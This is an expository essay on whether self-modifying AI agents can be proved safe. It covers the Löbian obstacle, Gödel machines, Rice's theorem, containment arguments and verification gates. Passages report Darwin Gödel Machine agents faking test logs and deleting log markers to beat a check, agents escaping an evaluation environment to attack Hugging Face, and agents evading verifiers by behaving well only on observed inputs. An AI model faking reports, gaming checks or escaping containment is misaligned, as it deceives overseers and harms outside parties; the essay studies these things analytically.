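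Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already described two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and the agents' deductive power never drops below a set level. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls them clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". One of the ideas, parametric polymorphism, replaces the number of remaining levels of trust with a symbol, κ, whose value is not fixed in the agent's system. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always build another like itself, so the chain does not end with an agent that finds κ was too small.

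### Acting on what is "assertible"

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University, starts with a smaller problem. A machine M may take a certain action once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system T and reports when it has proved A. After the report, M knows that T proves A, but it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

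The obvious repair is to change M's instructions so that "T proves A" permits whatever A permits, which means M doesn't need to infer A. This fails when M can prove "Either A is true or T proves A" but can't prove either half. The action should be permitted in both cases, but neither instruction applies.

Weaver therefore adds a predicate to the system, "is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for the statement. One axiom scheme allows M to infer "A is assertible" from A. No axiom allows the reverse inference, which would make Löb's theorem apply. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Under M's new instruction, if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". In the awkward case, each half of the either-or statement implies that A is assertible, so M may act.

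With this predicate, M never proves that its proof system is sound, but its programmers have instructed it to act much as if it were. Whether this is safe depends on the original system. Weaver proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves such a statement assertible. Consistency of the original axioms isn't enough. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but the enlarged version of it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

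A successor that acts for itself is harder to vouch for than an assistant that reports proofs, because the parent has to approve all the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act or, for an agent that modifies itself, restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor must act, he requires the parent to prove only that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the statement of the goal. The successor uses κ₂, its own successor uses κ₃, and so on, with each κ one greater than the next.

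The extra degree lets each agent approve its successor, and all the agents can use the same proof system. But ordinary whole numbers can't fall by one forever, so the κ's can't all be ordinary numbers. The system is consistent because ordinary numbers that start high enough satisfy any finite part of it. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem of delegated action, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

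The approval requires only that the successor will take some action and follow its own rule. Activating another agent counts as an action, so the proof still holds if every agent in the series activates the next and does nothing else toward the goal, much as in the procrastination paradox.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to a simpler approach, which he says someone else had suggested thirteen years earlier. The parent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, rather than proving safety directly. It can do this because it can see from the successor's code that the successor won't act without a proof. An observer who assumes that T is sound can conclude that the successor's actions are safe. The parent knows only that they will be provably safe, and its designers have to accept a rule for approving successors that requires no more than this.

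### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Being 99.9 percent sure that its successor's conclusions are true doesn't let an agent prove anything. According to Fallenstein and Soares, however, the procrastination paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proof.

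A probabilistic agent also needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics. A distant digit of pi is already determined, but someone who lacks the time to compute it may reasonably give each possibility a probability of 1/10. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Beliefs fail the classical test of rationality if a bookmaker could offer a set of bets that the believer would accept and that together would be certain to lose her money. Logical induction requires only that no such scheme be easy to find, given limits on its complexity and the computing it needs.

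The result has many good properties, including some that concern reasoning about itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain why it doesn't settle the question of successors. The reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had no time to think. This is a serious defect for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, since such an agent acts on commitments it would have made at the start. Also, at any finite time the reasoner has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and the statements needed to describe its complete state of belief are too long to be among them.

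Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their main theorem gives conditions under which an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself over the best action that doesn't. The agent knows only that it will later pick whichever action then has the highest expected utility, not which action that will be.

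The proof relies on the idea that an agent gains nothing by forcing a future choice if its future self will choose at least as well. Suppose an agent must choose a box tomorrow and today expects the green one to be worth 7 and the red one 5. If it values "whichever box I choose tomorrow" at 7 or more, it has no reason to rewrite itself to take the green one. But if it fears that it will compare them badly and values the free choice at 6.5, it will want the rewrite. The theorem excludes this second case by assuming that the agent's estimate for the unknown choice is at least as high as its estimate for the best known one. Demski and colleagues liken this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates Vinge's Principle.

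A further assumption rules out coordination failures. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem also covers only rewrites that are certain to work and that change the response to a single situation. The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches.

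Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem is about the agent's own expectations. It gives the agent no reason to change how it chooses, but an agent with mistaken beliefs may be wrong about this too. An agent that does not strictly prefer a rewrite might also accept one it considers equally good.

An undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption about the unknown choice. It allows the agent to underestimate that choice by some amount, and argues that the errors average out to zero as the agent learns. If the argument is correct, it makes the theorem more realistic, but the agent could still make infinitely many serious mistakes. For example, it could make one at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on while its average rate of error fell to zero. That would be excellent performance for most decisions, but an agent that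 made a mistake in rewriting its goal might never be able to correct it. Demski and colleagues expect a related limit on any realistic theorem, since an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Some readers of the 2013 draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* doubted that the work would bear on real AI. One commenter argued that there are so many possible models of a self-improving system that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant. He said one could equally model such a system as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its scoring weights according to which ones win games. He thought that spreading rationality and concern for global welfare would do more to reduce the risk.

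Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do. In chess, he argued, knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe even that method would be confused about what chess is. He conceded that logic is a poor way to represent most of the world outside a computer chip, and that the draft didn't solve the problem for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power.

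An agent cannot avoid this problem by choosing only successors that are easy to analyse. Suppose it treated rewrites as a Coq user treats programs and rejected any that lacked a safety proof. It would lose much more than a few unusual designs, because it would also have to reject successors that use the same policy, even an exact copy of itself, if they act on what they prove.

The agent could still keep one part of itself fixed. A commenter on the 2013 draft imagined an AI with fixed procedures for thinking and deciding, and beliefs that it could change. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for work on tiling agents, likewise preferred research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm, under which the rest could become very powerful. If the verifier never changes, the designers only have to approve it once, with whatever assumptions about soundness they like.

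Keeping some of the agent's procedures fixed avoids the obstacle as long as those procedures are good enough, and it may well be the most practical answer for agents of limited ability. It has two weaknesses. First, a goal makes sense only in relation to certain beliefs, and those beliefs can change, as the proposer himself noticed. Second, an agent may need to reason about its own future decisions even if it never changes its code. Another commenter gave the example of a sophisticated agent that gathers information because it expects to decide better with it, which already requires some trust in its later self.

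Other critics wanted to keep the long-term guarantee without relying on logic. They proposed bounding the chance of failure with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. For example, a gambler's money is a supermartingale if all her bets are fair. If she starts with £1 and stops when she has either nothing or £100, her chance of reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however many bets she makes. If the chance were higher, she would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

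For an agent, let Xₜ be a measure of danger between 0 and 1 after t rewrites, where 1 means that the goal has been lost for good. If each rewrite satisfies

E[Xₜ₊₁ given everything up to t] ≤ Xₜ,

then the average of Xₜ never rises above X₀. Since a lost goal contributes 1 to that average, the chance that the goal is lost by time t is at most X₀. With X₀ = 0.01, a billion rewrites carry a total risk of no more than 1 percent. Each rewrite may involve some chance of failure, as long as a chance of becoming safer balances it.

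The mathematics is correct, and it shows that proof isn't the only way to keep risks from accumulating over many rewrites. Defenders of the logical approach replied that the argument restates the goal without saying how to reach it, since somebody still has to define X and show that the inequality holds at every step. If the evidence comes from tests, it may not apply when the agent meets new conditions or becomes a new kind of agent. A critic answered that some statistical methods don't assume unchanging conditions, and that the restatement is useful because it suggests a design in which the agent accepts a risk only when it expects to gain information that reduces later risks by at least as much. That design still requires well-calibrated probabilities, because an agent that underestimates the danger of a rewrite can wrongly conclude that the inequality holds.

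### Two Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself only with a proof. While running a program, it searches for a proof that a certain rewrite would do better than carrying on unchanged, and it makes the rewrite when it finds one. It can also rewrite the search procedure.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as nearly the same as their own agent, with a fallback policy of remaining a Gödel machine. It therefore runs into the Löbian obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same proof system. The fallback adds another difficulty, because to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on, the machine has to prove something about how well it would do if it carried on. It can't rule out that T is inconsistent. If T were inconsistent, the verifier might accept a proof of anything, including, by luck, a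 proof that favors the best possible action. So the machine can't prove that the rewrite would beat carrying on, however obvious the improvement.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that still rewrites itself but does not require proof that each change helps. The system began with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent could change the code around the language model, such as its editing tools and its way of working through a problem, but not the model itself. At each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, had it study its own failures and write a modified version of itself, and then scored the new version on programming tasks. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, even those with low scores, so a change that did no good at first could still lead to a better agent later.

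Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages. The Löbian obstacle never came up, because no agent had to vouch for its successor. An outside process evaluated the agents, and it could discard a bad rewrite and go back to an earlier agent. This works as long as the outside process can contain the agents and recognize a bad one. A set of programming tasks can distinguish an agent that solves half of them from one that solves a fifth, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million decisions.

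The researchers also reported that some agents gamed the measure. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't, and faked logs to match. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these false claims, and scored it with a check that looked for certain markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which hid the false claims from the check without stopping them.

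Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented the rewrite, because the rewrite did raise the score and a proof of that would have been correct. Schmidhuber's machine could have made the same rewrite if it had been given the same score to maximize and a way around the Löbian obstacle.

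## Whether undecidability theorems make friendliness unprovable

The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but an observer with a stronger proof system can often prove what the agent can't. Undecidability theorems, which show that no algorithm can answer certain questions, seem to limit observers as well.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about the function a program computes, meaning what it returns for each input. The function may be partial, because a program can run forever on some inputs and return nothing. Let P be a set of such functions. P is non-trivial if some programs compute a function in P and others don't. The theorem is that for every non-trivial P, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its function is in P.

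The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could determine whether any given program halts on any given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes another program's code and uses D to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. If D's answer is "halts", G loops forever, and otherwise G halts. D's answer must therefore be wrong when G receives its own code, so D cannot exist.

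Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program:

1. Run M on w in a simulation that can't affect anything outside it.
2. If the simulation finishes, do something harmful.

This program is harmless exactly if M never halts on w. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program is harmless could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The same construction works for other properties if we change what the program does in step 2.

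Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text or running time. Anyone can check whether a program has at most 100 instructions, or whether it halts within five steps on a given input. Designers can use such checks because a property of the text can guarantee a property of the function the program computes. Suppose a checker accepts a program only if its last instruction is "multiply by 2" and nothing else in the program can change or skip that instruction. If that instruction always doubles a whole number, every program the checker accepts returns only even numbers. The checker rejects `f(x)+f(x)`, which also returns only even numbers, so it doesn't decide evenness in general and doesn't contradict the theorem.

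Two agents can return the same actions for different reasons, so an agent's decision criterion isn't a property of the function it computes. But no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a given instruction will ever run. Defining friendliness as a property of the criterion therefore doesn't make a universal friendliness checker possible.

### Catching harm and clearing the harmless

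It is easier to confirm that a program is harmful than that it is harmless. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must judge from a program's code whether it may run. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by simulating the program until it opens the safe. But no procedure can confirm every program that obeys the rule without also approving some that break it. If the rule is "eventually answer every request", no procedure can confirm every violation either, because an answer that hasn't come yet may still come.

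One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

For any sound T, some safe programs have no proof of safety in T. A computer can list all the proofs in T, so it can list all the programs that T proves safe. If that list contained every safe program, it would give the gatekeeper a procedure that Pérez-Acle proves impossible.

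We can even write down a program that is missing from the list. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs a checker on its own code and misbehaves if the checker approves it. An accurate checker can't approve it, so the program behaves well. The equivalent for a proof system is a program that searches T for a proof of its own harmlessness and does harm if it finds one. If T is sound, the search never succeeds and the program never does harm. This argument proves the program harmless, but it can't be carried out in T because it assumes that T is sound. As with the chicken rule, an observer can prove something that T can't. Strengthening T doesn't remove the problem, since the same construction gives a new harmless program that the stronger system can't prove harmless. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook of n bits leaves out a compliant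 program of roughly n bits.

Such programs may be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not much like a designed AI, so this is weak evidence about how often a designer would encounter such a program.

The difference between confirming harm and confirming safety also explains why testing can't replace proof. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, note that OpenAI said it had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing can prove a system unsafe by finding one successful attack, but it can't prove that no attack exists, because that is a claim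 about every possible attack and tests can only try finitely many.

A superintelligence might find far more proofs than people can, but it still wouldn't be a universal checker. Kang and Kim consider any program that suggests candidate proofs to a reliable proof checker and gives up after a limited number of attempts. Every proof the checker accepts is valid, but each such program gives up on infinitely many provable statements.

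### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies these results to AI. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 and received a lot of press attention. It assumes the best case, in which people have already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Containing a program R then requires a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether R will harm humans when given D, the state of the world, as input. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks R if Harm returns yes. Alfonseca and colleagues use the two-step program above to prove that no algorithm computes Harm for every R and D.

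An undecidability theorem is about all programs, so applying it to a particular superintelligence requires further assumptions. One argument starts from the assumptions that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Its conclusion is that nobody can compute whether such a machine will do harm.

But a machine's harmlessness isn't undecidable just because the machine can simulate every program. In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running a Turing machine M harms nobody, because M has no contact with the outside world. The harm comes only from the instruction after the simulation. A machine is harmless, whatever it simulates, if no path through its code leads from its simulations to a harmful operation.

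CSER's reply compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, which doesn't stop us from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a designer needs a proof about only one program of her choosing, and she can write it to make a proof easier to find. CSER adds that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but people choose what to work out for a reason, and a superintelligence would presumably choose programs that are likely to finish and be useful.

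The point about subroutines concedes too much, since an agent can safely run arbitrary subroutines if it controls what happens to their output. CSER's main point is correct but limited. CSER doesn't claim that AI systems will be predictable in practice, and it calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated an appeal to formal verification. They say that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. But engineers have verified an operating system, as CSER mentions, and people write operating systems in Turing-complete languages. Some programs in such a language are impossible to analyse,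 but others are easy, such as one that only returns 0. A proof also doesn't have to restrict the inputs, since it can cover all of them at once. Nobody knows how to verify a program as complicated as a superintelligence, or how to write "harms humans" as a condition on its code. These are fair objections, but they don't follow from the undecidability of Harm.

The paper also argues from busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. The record for machines with five working states was 4,098 symbols, after 47,176,870 steps. People believed that about 40 other machines of that size never halt, but couldn't prove it. The paper concludes that if machines this small are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved all the remaining five-state machines with a proof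 checked in Coq. No general method can do this for machines of every size, but specific proofs were enough for these. The record dated from 1989, which shows how hard such proofs can be, though nobody had designed these machines to be understood.

### Unbounded learning and provable properties

Mark Waser argued in 2012 that a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. We can test this claim on a program that returns `2*f(x)`, where f is a universal computer. The input x can contain any program and its data, and f runs that program and returns the whole number it produces, so f can learn anything that a program can learn. No algorithm can determine for every x whether f will return anything, but we can still prove that every output of `2*f(x)` is even.

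*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will have undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. The doubled universal computer does have undecidable behaviour, but we can still prove other things about it.

Someone who agrees with Waser could reply that a guarantee of even outputs is worthless. Any message, including a harmful one, can be written as a number and doubled, so the guarantee doesn't limit what f can express and protects nobody. A useful guarantee has to exclude some outputs. A filter on an agent's actions would do this without limiting what the agent can work out, but it could limit what the agent learns by experiment, since an agent that may not release a virus can't observe the effects of releasing one.

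Waser's claim is more plausible if unbounded learning includes the freedom to change any part of the program in any way, since no property would then be guaranteed to survive. But the designers could let the system change any instruction as long as it first proves that every output will still be even. It could then replace `2*f(x)` with `f(x)+f(x)`, but not with `3*f(x)`, because it would find no valid proof for that change.

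### Self-modification as an operation on programs

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to agents that rewrite themselves. He numbers all programs and represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes a program's number and returns the number of its next version. Φ must be computable and defined for every program. An agent that starts as program x₀ becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁) and so on.

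His main theorem concerns a safety property P, and it makes three assumptions:

- The function that the next version computes depends only on the function that the present version computes, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never returns anything lacks P, and so does its next version.
- At least one program that has P turns into one that lacks it.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite preserves its status, meaning that the program either has P both before and after the rewrite or lacks P both times. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the rewrite preserves the program's status". This property depends only on the function the program computes, because of the first assumption. It is also non-trivial, because it is true of the program that never returns anything and false of at least one program that has P.

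Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to derive what he calls the Safety-Generality Dichotomy. If an agent never stops changing the function it computes, no algorithm can certify that a property of the agent will persist. He identifies agents that do eventually stop with narrow AI, and concludes that a truly general AI can't be certified to stay safe.

The dichotomy doesn't follow from the theorem. For example, let P be "returns an even number on every input". Let Φ turn each program into a new one that first runs the old program on input 0. If the result is 0, the new program returns 1 on every input. Otherwise, given any input, it returns the old program's output on that input, plus 2.

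All three of the theorem's assumptions hold. The next version depends only on what the old program returns. If the old program never returns anything, neither does the new one. The program that always returns 0 has P, but its next version always returns 1. By the theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rewrite preserves its status.

If the starting program always returns 2, its successors always return 4, then 6, then 8, and so on. The function changes at every rewrite, but we can easily prove by induction that every version returns only even numbers. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every starting program, while the dichotomy implies that we couldn't have a guarantee for this one.

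An AI can also be general even if its function never changes. A universal computer always computes the same function, which takes a program and its data and returns the result. Conversely, the program that counts up by twos changes its function at every rewrite but is not general. An agent can learn without changing its function if the function's input includes everything the agent has observed.

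Gumbau Mezquita's other main result, which he calls Faithful Evasion, is about testing. At each stage, a verifier observes the agent's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. The verifier is "faithful" if it approves any agent that behaves correctly on all of them. He describes a sequence of agents that behave correctly on exactly the inputs the verifier will observe and incorrectly on all the others. The verifier therefore approves every agent in the sequence, even though they all violate the property.

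This is a good reason not to rely on tests that an agent can anticipate. But he also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of an agent's behaviour and so has the same weakness. He overlooks verifiers that read code. Anyone who reads the code of an agent in his sequence will find the instruction that makes it misbehave on unobserved inputs. The proof that `2*f(x)` is even covers infinitely many inputs without anyone having to test them.

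Gumbau Mezquita argues that handing the job to another AI doesn't help, because a supervisor that can audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. This may be true if the supervisor has to work out the other system's behaviour unaided. But if the other system has to supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, which a short, fixed program can do.

### An agent that accepts only proved rewrites

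Gumbau Mezquita's theorem may not cover an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the next version will be safe and will apply the same rule. Whether such an agent accepts a rewrite can depend on how clearly the code is written, since one of two programs that compute the same function may have a much shorter proof. This dependence can violate his first assumption.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that this agent is unsafe or that its safety can't be proved. Φ applies to every program, including those that rewrite themselves without any proof. One of these may well turn from safe to unsafe, which is all the third assumption requires. The induction over rewrites covers only versions descended from the designers' first program, so the theorem doesn't contradict it.

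Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem doesn't apply if the designers limit Φ to a few changes that always keep a safe program safe, though he adds that this reduces the capacity for self-improvement. He argues that proof-carrying code, in which a program must come with a proof of its safety, doesn't solve the logical problem, because nothing guarantees in general that the repeated checks are correct. But the designers need only one correct proof checker and a sound proof system. The agent may be unable to prove that the system is sound, but that difficulty comes from Löb's theorem rather than Rice's.

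Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) address this kind of agent more directly in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They study a gate, an automatic procedure that must accept or reject every proposed rewrite. They prove that no gate can be both sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current version scores 0. A proposed replacement can run the gate on itself, return 0 if the gate accepts it, and return 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that is no better or rejects one that is better.

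Letting the gate choose at random doesn't avoid this limit. If it judged every rewrite correctly with probability at least two-thirds, a computer could go through all its possible coin tosses and take the more probable answer. The result would be a gate that is always right, which undecidability rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to find a rewrite that the gate misjudges, but such a rewrite still exists.

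A gate that accepts only rewrites with valid proofs is sound if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues give Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as the standard example. Their theorem implies that such a gate will reject infinitely many real improvements, which limits the agent's progress without making it less safe.

It is hard to tell how much progress the agent would lose. The "infinitely many" lost improvements could include endless rewordings of a few programs, and a rejected program may do the same thing as another that has a proof. But some of the lost improvements could be important.

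Moser and colleagues make the gate both sound and complete by giving it a time limit and a finite list of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate, but its guarantee covers only what the candidates do within the limit. Suppose an agent can solve 100 tasks, but none within the limit. Each rewrite makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another, and the gate correctly verifies that each rewrite raises the measured score. After 50 rewrites, that score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 100 to 50.

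Others have given up requiring proof because proofs about learning systems are so hard to obtain. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a rewrite when there is enough statistical evidence that it improves a chosen measure, and they limit the risk of mistaken acceptances over the whole series of rewrites. They describe their guarantees as weaker than proof. The guarantees also cover only the chosen measure, so they wouldn't prevent the kind of decline that Moser and colleagues describe.

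### What restricted designs cost

When the required property is a simple prohibition, an agent can reject programs that obey it but can't be proved to, without losing any useful behaviour. The agent can take any program that never opens the safe and replace every instruction to open it with an instruction to stop. The new program provably never opens the safe, because its code no longer contains a way to do so. It also behaves exactly like the old one, which never reached those instructions. This works even for the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. If the conjecture is false, the new program will stop instead.

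The trick depends on recognising the forbidden action when the program is about to take it. If that is hard, as it may be with messages that could lead someone to harm, a cautious filter would have to block some harmless actions too, and the agent would lose some ability.

Requiring an answer to every request has a cost even when everything is well defined. Suppose that every program in a language halts on every input, as in Coq, and list the programs that take and return whole numbers as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Now consider the function

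g(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

A computer can calculate g(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding 1, and this always halts. But no program in the language computes g. If pₖ did, then pₖ(k) would equal pₖ(k) + 1. So the language leaves out some computable functions entirely, not just some ways of computing them. It also can't be used to write its own interpreter, since that would make g easy to compute.

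Programmers often make milder trade-offs of this kind. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict how people write programs so that a compiler can check certain properties before the program runs. A type system may reject a program that would have worked, and the programmer must then rewrite it.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose that designers instead start with components that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. For example, if two programs return only even numbers, then so does a program that adds their outputs. A finite set of components can produce infinitely many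 systems this way, each with a proof that it is aligned.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network without loops always halts, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. If the input has L bits, we could in principle check the network's output on all 2^L inputs. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 checks. Other methods may be faster for particular networks, but there is no reason to expect one to be fast for all of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for such networks, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The paper adds that this doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify.

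Melo and colleagues suggest filtering outputs instead of checking every input in advance. A judge function tests each output before anyone receives it, and the system returns a harmless default if the output fails. Any output that gets through has therefore passed the test, whatever the network does internally. Halting is necessary only to guarantee that the user gets an answer.

The guarantee can fail when the system runs in a loop, as AI agents do. A judge that approves each message separately may miss a harmful plan spread over many messages, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, and a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better basis for a proof because the code ensures that the system stops. The penalty only gives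 the agent a reason to stop, so a proof would also have to show that the agent acts on it.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that undecidability returns even if AI is restricted to finite machines that halt. He grants that an algorithm can check any one finite system, though the check may be impractically slow. But a self-modifying agent could turn into many different finite systems, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements true of every finite structure.

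As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a general method but not particular proofs. For example, we can prove by induction on the number of people that every finite line of people has a last person. The designers of a self-modifying agent need to prove one such statement about the systems their agent can turn into.

Melo and colleagues claim only that making every system halt ensures that an algorithm could determine whether each one is aligned, perhaps after an impractically long time. A system that halts may still be misaligned. The filter avoids the long calculation, but somebody has to write the judge function, which they consider the main practical difficulty.

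## What a proof about an agent's goal would leave unproved

The undecidability theorems don't rule out a proof about one carefully designed agent. But even if such a proof showed its designers how the agent chooses its actions, they wouldn't yet know whether those actions would be good for people.

Take a delivery robot. In each situation x, its program lists the available plans, gives each plan a rating r(x, a), and carries out the plan with the highest rating. As with the simplified chess program, the designers can prove that the robot's choice A(x) satisfies

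r(x, A(x)) ≥ r(x, a) for every plan a on the list.

Suppose they also prove that every rewrite keeps this part of the program intact.

### A rating that leaves something out

Suppose a plan's rating is minus the delivery time in minutes. Going round a crowded market takes 12 minutes, and driving through it at full speed takes 4. The ratings are −12 and −4, so the theorem guarantees that the robot will drive through the crowd.

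The designers could subtract 1,000 from a plan's rating for each injury it is likely to cause. The robot would then avoid the market, but it might wait for a customer on the only wheelchair ramp into a pharmacy, because nobody thought to include blocked ramps. Yampolskiy's point about harmful paths to a good result applies to any harm that the rating omits.

Some harms are hard to include because they depend on the details of other systems. The robot might send an ordinary request to a lift, set off an unknown bug in the lift's software and trap the passengers. A LessWrong commenter who favours proof-carrying code gave a similar example of innocent-looking requests that trigger a bug in someone else's database server. Proving that a program never damages anything else requires a description of every way other things can break, whereas proving that it resists attack requires a description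 of only the program and its inputs.

### A false map

The robot uses a map to rate its plans. If the map shows a frozen pond as a car park, a route across the pond may get the highest rating. The robot will then take that route, as the theorem guarantees, and may fall through the ice. Yudkowsky and colleagues allowed for such mistakes in 2010, when they limited the guarantee to what an agent is trying to do given its knowledge.

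The designers can say more if they know how accurate the ratings are. Let v(x, a) be the true value of plan a, and suppose that every rating is within ε of the true value. Then for any plan b on the list,

v(x, A(x)) ≥ r(x, A(x)) − ε ≥ r(x, b) − ε ≥ v(x, b) − 2ε.

So the robot's plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If every rating is accurate to within a minute, the robot loses at most two minutes.

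This argument holds only if the robot rates every plan accurately. If it rates 999 of 1,000 routes perfectly but mistakenly rates the pond route as the quickest, it will take the pond route every time. A low average error does little to prevent this, because choosing the highest-rated plan tends to select plans whose ratings are too high.

### A robot that stays in the depot

The list of plans presumably includes staying in the depot. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, an accident is worth −1,000,000, and each trip has a 1-in-500,000 chance of an accident. The expected value of a trip is 1 − 2 = −1. Staying in the depot is worth 0, so the robot never leaves, even though everything its designers proved about it is still true.

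The designers might try to prove that every parcel eventually arrives, which is a liveness property. Adding a deadline, such as "within an hour of the order", turns it into a safety property, because any violation then happens at an identifiable moment. But the robot's code can't ensure that parcels arrive, since a flood may close every road.

The designers could prove from the code, assuming that the clock works, that the robot always records a delivery or reports a failure within an hour. A robot that reports failure every time would also satisfy this. To rule that out, they would need premises about how often the roads are passable.

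### Hardware that departs from the code

Proofs about code usually assume that memory keeps what the program stores there. Computers commonly use a single bit for a number's sign. If an agent rates a disastrous plan at −1,000,000 and a fault flips that bit, the rating becomes +1,000,000 and the agent ranks the plan first.

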